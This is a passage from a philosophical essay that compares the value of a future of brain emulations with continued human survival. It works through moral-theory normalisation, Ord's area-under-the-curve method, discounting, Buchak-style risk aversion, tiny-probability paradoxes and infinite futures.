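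However, the result depends on a prior that nobody can state with confidence. Suppose the four outcomes in Moorhouse and MacAskill's table are equally likely in the prior. The standard deviations of the three theories' values are then about 0.71, 0.79 and 4,330. Dividing each theory's values by its standard deviation gives averages of 0.35 for the safety-focused option and 0.46 for the upside-focused one. Suppose instead that the prior probabilities are 10 per cent for the best future, 40 per cent for common-sense utopia, 49.9 per cent for extinction and 0.1 per cent for the worst future. The standard deviations become about 0.30, 0.43 and 316, and the averages become 0.66 and 0.08. Because the worst future is rarer in this prior, the third theory's values are less spread out, so we divide the very negative value it assigns to that future by a smaller number. Using their own assumptions,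 Moorhouse and MacAskill found the two options close, with safety slightly ahead.

*Moral Uncertainty* tentatively avoids such a broad prior by considering only the options in the decision at hand, which are much easier to list than all conceivable ones. But when there are just two equally weighted options, the method gives every theory the same gap between them, so the option with more credence behind it wins, however much is at stake according to each theory. Safety would win here by two theories to one. The method is also unsuitable for a lasting scale of futures, because adding or removing an option can change how the others rank.

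Some philosophers doubt that theories should have an equal say. A theory can't be treated unfairly in the way a person can, and some theories may imply that more is at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say tells us how theories really compare. Broome thinks the units of most theories of value can't be compared. Even so, someone unsure which theory is right still has to decide, and variance normalisation could be a fair way to do so without claiming that the units really match.

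Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing theories in pairs. The theory with no limits and the theory with only an upper limit both count additional suffering in full, so they plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is. We make them agree by multiplying the values of the theory with no limits by 10,000. The two theories with an upper limit plausibly agree about good futures, so their values stay the same. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the theory with no limits and 1 on the other two. This gives the following averages, shown with those from the other methods.

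| Normalisation | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Variance, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance, worst future rare | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Pairwise agreement | 167 | 1,667 |

Values can be compared only within a row, since each row has its own unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the variance and pairwise methods the most plausible, and under both methods the difference between extinction and the best future is largest on the unbounded theory. They conclude that unbounded theories should most influence choices among futures better than extinction, which again leaves most of the value in a narrow range of futures. The pairwise argument for this depends on the judgement that a unit of suffering means the same thing in two theories, even though the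 theories differ on how much happiness could make up for it.

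## How value adds up over long futures

To score a whole future, we need a rule for combining what happens at different times. In his reply to Caplan at Econlib, Hanson assumed that the rule was an integral over the entire future. If *n(t)* is the number of people alive at time *t*, and *w(t)* is their average wellbeing per year, the integral is

*V = ∫ n(t) × w(t) dt*.

We multiply the population at each moment by how well its members are doing, and add up the results until nobody is left. If ten billion people each live at 0.5 units a year for a century, the total value is 500 billion units.

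### The area under a curve

Ord treats this idea most fully in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws a curve whose height is the value of humanity at each moment. The value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its duration. The height can be total wellbeing, but it can also include art, knowledge or nature, or subtract something for inequality among people alive at the same time.

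The method works only if value is roughly numerical and every good or bad thing happens at a particular time, so that we can value each period without looking at the others. The total view meets both conditions, and Ord thinks critical-level views do too. The average view, applied to everyone who ever lives, does not, because whether a new person raises the average depends on how people lived thousands of years earlier. Bounded views, which cap the value of the whole future, don't meet the conditions for a similar reason. People who care about progress may also object, because the method gives a civilisation that rises from misery to bliss the same total value as one that falls from bliss to misery.

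Ord uses the curve to compare four ways of changing the future.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if the end moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Higher by a fixed amount | Amount × duration | – |
| Enhancement | Higher by a fixed percentage | Percentage × total value | – |
| Advancement | Everything happens some years earlier | (Final height − present height) × years | −Present height × years |
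| Speed-up | Everything happens at a faster rate | (Final height − average height) × time saved | −Average height × time saved |

Hanson thought we might make the em world arrive a bit sooner, which would be an advancement. If something external, such as the Sun, will end civilisation, then having the em world arrive a year earlier replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level. But if civilisation will end through its own technology, the end also comes a year earlier, and we only skip a year of life as it is now. Ord adds that even in a million-year future with a fixed end, a one-year advancement is worth only about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in our chance of surviving present dangers.

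Running ems faster also compresses the curve, but if we count subjective time, it becomes taller in the same proportion, so the area stays the same.

### One em era against a million years of humanity

A typical species lasts about a million years, according to Ord, and ours has already lasted about 300,000. Suppose that human persistence means eight billion people at any time for another million years. For the em era, take Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times ours, and suppose that the era lasts a year and a half, with a trillion ems. If we count subjective time, on the grounds that a fast em has just as many thoughts and feelings in its year as we do in ours, the totals are

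*humans: 8 × 10⁹ people × 10⁶ years = 8 × 10¹⁵ person-years*

*ems: 10¹² ems × 1,000 × 1.5 years = 1.5 × 10¹⁵ subjective years*.

The em curve is 125,000 times as high as the human curve, but the human curve is about 670,000 times as long, so the area under the human curve is more than five times as large. If all these years are equally good, the em era on its own is worse than human persistence. Human persistence would overtake it after 187,500 years, which is less time than our species has existed.

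Hanson's figure of a trillion is the size of one em community, not of the whole population. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he observes that community sizes in each era have been roughly the square of those in the era before. Foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50, farmers in villages of 500 to 2,000, and most people now live in urban areas of 100,000 to ten million. Squaring once more gives about a trillion, and Hanson mentions in Overcoming Bias' *A City Is A Village Of Villages* that he had already reached this figure by other means. He thinks most ems might live in a handful of huge cities, or perhaps just one. If there were six cities of a trillion ems each, the em era would contain 9 × 10¹⁵ subjective years and would rank above human persistence even without counting what followed.

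The em population would also grow quickly. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) found that world output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each past era. If the number of ems grows 256-fold during their era and ends at a trillion, the total is about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ subjective years. If it starts at a trillion, the total is 6.9 × 10¹⁶. The human total is just as uncertain, because Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable for roughly another billion years, and a constant population of eight billion over that time would live 8 × 10¹⁸ person-years. The example shows that the total for a very short era of very many fast minds can be in the same range as that for the whole future of an ordinary species, but it doesn't prove that humans come out ahead.

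### What would have to follow the em era

Hanson's score of 5 for the em future depended on what might come after the em era. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says only that something else may happen, "I know not what", and that both humans and retired ems will care greatly about it.

With a trillion ems on average, the em era falls 6.5 × 10¹⁵ years short of human persistence. If a later civilisation would have *S* years of equally good experience and arises with probability *p*, the em future is better on average when

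*p × S > 6.5 × 10¹⁵*.

| Chance of a later civilisation | Years of experience it needs | Time a trillion minds at human speed would take |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6,500 years |
| 1 in 2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 13,000 years |
| 1 in 10 | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 65,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ | 650,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 6.5 billion years |

These requirements are modest compared with estimates of what a spacefaring civilisation could hold. The successor could also be biological. If biological humans survived the em era and then had more than an 81 per cent chance of surviving for the same million years, the em future would be better even if no digital minds existed after that era.

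Hanson's scores suggest that he expected far more than this minimum. He scored the arrival of ems as thirty times as important as the loss of biological humans. If a population of eight billion humans would otherwise have lasted a million years, the gain from ems is 2.4 × 10¹⁷ person-years, and the em era supplies less than 1 per cent of it. Hanson may have expected humans to last a much shorter time, which would make the implied gain smaller. But anyone who shares his scores and expects humans to have a long future must believe that what follows the em era will be enormous.

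### Discounting later wellbeing

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. Suppose we discount wellbeing by 1 per cent per calendar year, starting when ems arrive in one future but not the other. A year of life a century later then counts for a bit more than a third as much as one at the start, and a year of life a thousand years later counts for about 1/22,000 as much.

At that rate, a million years add up to only about 100 undiscounted ones, so the human total falls from 8 × 10¹⁵ to about 8 × 10¹¹. The em era ends before discounting has much effect, so its total falls only from 1.5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.49 × 10¹⁵, almost 1,900 times the human total. A much lower rate would also reverse the ranking. The two totals are equal at about 0.0005 per cent a year, a rate at which the weight of a life takes 130,000 years to halve.

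But discounting also removes Hanson's own reason for scoring the em future highly. At 1 per cent a year, the value of a civilisation that needed a million years to settle other galaxies would be divided by a number more than 4,000 digits long. Almost all the value counted would come from the first few centuries, and the em era would rank higher because it comes early.

Ord discusses four reasons for discounting and rejects all of them for this purpose.

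The most familiar reason for discounting the future concerns money. A pound received now can earn interest, and people who are richer in the future will get less out of an extra pound. These are good reasons to discount money, but we are adding up wellbeing, which already reflects both effects, and a happy year is no less happy because the person living it is rich.

Another reason for discounting is that people seem to prefer good things sooner, such as one treat now over two later. Ord doubts that this is a considered preference, since it is hard to distinguish from weakness of will. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, including their children and future generations. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, as did the economists Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod, because it treats people as less important for being born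 later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, preventing one death today would be better than preventing 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

The third reason to give later benefits less weight is that the future may not happen. This reason is sound, but Ord thinks we should put the risk into the probabilities and not into a fixed discount rate. Suppose that an em society goes through a thousand years of politics in each calendar year and has a 1 per cent chance of collapse in each of those subjective years. It can then expect to last 100 subjective years, or about five calendar weeks, and a trillion ems would have 10¹⁴ years of experience. Humans with the same risk per calendar year could expect only 8 × 10¹¹ person-years. But if their annual risk were one in a million, they could expect 8 × 10¹⁵, or 80 times as much as the ems. The ranking therefore depends on how stable each society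 is, which a single discount rate for both futures would hide.

Finally, some economists have argued that we have to discount because value that goes on forever adds up to infinity. Discounting doesn't always prevent this. If value grows by 2 per cent a year and we discount it by 1 per cent, the total still grows without limit. Making the sums easier would also be an odd reason to decide that our descendants matter less.

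Discounting has one practical advantage, since nobody has to guess what will happen in 100,000 years. Ord grants that forecasts this long are unreliable. But the comparison between an em civilisation and the rest of human history depends on the distant future, so a method that ignores the distant future does not make that comparison.

### A future is a gamble over many continuations

An em future could continue in many ways, and so far we have taken the average of their values. Buchak's rule for giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, which Mogensen applies to human survival, works as follows. We start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes,

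*risk-weighted value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)*,

where *p* is the probability of the best. If *r(p) = p*, this is the ordinary average. If *r(p) = p²*, a one-in-two chance of the better outcome counts as one in four.

How much caution lowers the score of an em future depends on how widely its possible outcomes are spread. Each of the three gambles below has an average score of 5, which is Hanson's score for the em future.

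| Possible values of the em future | Ordinary average | Risk-weighted, *r(p) = p²* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 2, each with probability 1/2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 with probability 3/8, otherwise 2 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 or 0, each with probability 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 |

All three still beat a guaranteed 2, Hanson's score for human persistence. But at the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable, an even chance counts as only a one-in-six chance. The last gamble is then worth about 1.7, so human persistence ranks higher.

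Pettigrew used the same theory to argue that even moderately cautious people should prefer human extinction. Mogensen sets out his model, which measures value in years of very good life.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |
| Extinction this century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Mediocre, or good but short | About 99 in 100 | 10¹¹ |
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |

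If humanity survives, the average value is about 10¹⁴, far above the value of extinction. With *r(p) = p²*, the chance of long misery counts about double, while the chance of long happiness counts as only one in ten billion. The risk-weighted value of survival is then about −2 trillion, so extinction is better by this measure.

Mogensen objects that the model treats extinction as safe. Animals would live on after us, and something with worse values than ours might take over, so a cautious person has reason to fear extinction too. He also points out that our uncertainty about how much good or bad there is elsewhere in the universe changes what a cautious person should choose.

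His example is a choice between 2 units of wellbeing for certain and an even chance of 1 or 4. With *r(p) = p²*, the gamble is worth 1.75, so the certain 2 is better. Now suppose that the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The risk-weighted total is then 5.4 with the certain option and 5.57 with the gamble, so the gamble is better. Both options are now risky, and the small extra risk in the gamble matters less. When Mogensen adds a 20 per cent chance that the rest of the universe contains 10²⁵ units of happiness, and an equal chance that it contains as much misery, even extremely cautious people in Pettigrew's model prefer survival. This restores the preference for survival, but, like some bounded views, it makes the ranking depend on aliens we may never meet.

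Buchak thinks we should be especially cautious when our choices mainly affect future people, because we don't know what risks they would accept. Mogensen replies with a lottery in which two cautious people each prefer one option for themselves, although the other gives them more total wellbeing whichever ticket is drawn. Respecting their attitudes may mean choosing the option they prefer, but that doesn't make its outcome better. The argument for caution therefore concerns how we may treat people rather than which future is best. It is also hard to apply to ems who would exist in only some of the outcomes, because they have no level of wellbeing to compare in the others.

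Hardly anyone thinks we should seek out risks on behalf of future people, so someone unsure whether to be neutral or cautious about risk might compromise by being slightly cautious. But if the only alternative to neutrality is the view that people may choose their own attitude to risk, neutrality is acceptable on both views.

### Tiny chances of vast futures

The condition *p × S > 6.5 × 10¹⁵* sets no lower limit on *p*. If the em era could lead to 10⁵⁸ digital lives of a century each, a probability of about one in 10⁴⁴ is enough to put the em future ahead. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and it is hard to believe the ranking should depend on one. Caution of Buchak's kind doesn't help much. With *r(p) = p²*, a later civilisation with a one-in-a-million chance would have to be a million times larger than it would without that caution, but it could still be large enough to put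 the em future ahead.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that refusing to base decisions on such chances also has drawbacks. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent of its current value, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

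We can respond in three ways. On a reckless view, we accept the final ticket, and more generally prefer some tiny chance of a large enough reward to any finite good we could have for certain. On a timid view, we reject one of the trades, so at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Or we can give up transitivity and say that every ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

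The total view combined with ordinary averages is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, which follows from any bounded view, is also hard to accept, though many people will find it more sensible. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A clearly better version saves 10,000 lives in 99 per cent of the cases in which the first machine works, and 999 in the rest. The next version saves 100,000 or 998 in those same cases, and each later version multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one from the smaller. The thousandth improved version has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and otherwise saves none. If each version is better than the last, this one must be better than the first machine, but on a timid view it may not be.

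Timid views also make distant events matter in strange ways. In some cases, whether it is better to create a trillion times as many good lives, with a trillion times the probability, depends on how many people might exist in a galaxy we can't affect.

A more direct solution is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A flourishing em civilisation might have a one-in-ten chance of arising, but each exact history it could have is far less likely than one in a million. If we list the histories separately, we ignore the civilisation altogether. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ignores only the most extreme good and bad results of a gamble, except to break ties. This version doesn't depend on how finely we describe the outcomes, but it still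 has the problems of timidity. A civilisation just above the threshold could decide the ranking, while a slightly less likely one that was a billion times better would have almost no effect on it.

None of this shows that tiny probabilities favour ems, because there is also some chance that the em era would lead to astronomical suffering. Beckstead and Thomas, like Moorhouse and MacAskill, doubt that there is a limit to how bad it could be. If we rank futures by very small chances, we have to weigh a tiny chance of immense good against a tiny chance of immense evil, with little evidence about either.

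### Futures that never end

Another problem with reckless views, according to Beckstead and Thomas, is that they rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any guaranteed finite one. On these views, even the slightest chance that digital minds could live good lives forever would outweigh everything that could happen in a finite future.

Adding up wellbeing stops being useful when futures last forever. If eight billion humans lived good lives forever, their total wellbeing would be infinite. It would also be infinite if there were sixteen billion of them with equally good lives, or if the eight billion first went through a million years of misery. All three futures have the same total, although the second seems better than the first and the third seems worse.

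Ord avoids the problem by considering only futures of finite length and asking how they compare as the length increases. Whatever date we stop at, sixteen billion people have had twice as much wellbeing as eight billion, so their future is better. The third future is worse than the first at every date because it includes a million years of misery.

This repair doesn't cover every gamble. Ord notes that a future's expected value can be infinite even if that future is certain to end. Suppose the chance of civilisation lasting more than *t* years is 1/*t*, so that it has a one-in-ten chance of passing ten years and a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing a hundred. The years between 10 and 100 then add about 2.3 years to its expected lifetime. The years between 100 and 1,000 add another 2.3, as does every further tenfold increase, so the expected lifetime is infinite. Ord is hopeful that hyperreal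 numbers could help. These include infinite quantities of different sizes, so twice an infinite amount is larger than the original.

When we compare humans with ems, we also have to choose which clock to use. Suppose that a billion ems run forever at a thousand times human speed, and that eight billion humans live forever, with every subjective year equally good. If we stop both futures at the same calendar date, the ems have had 125 times as much experience as the humans. If we stop them when each mind, or its successors, has lived through the same number of subjective years, the humans have had eight times as much as the ems. The choice of stopping point can therefore decide which endless future is better, though it doesn't matter for finite futures, where we eventually count everything.
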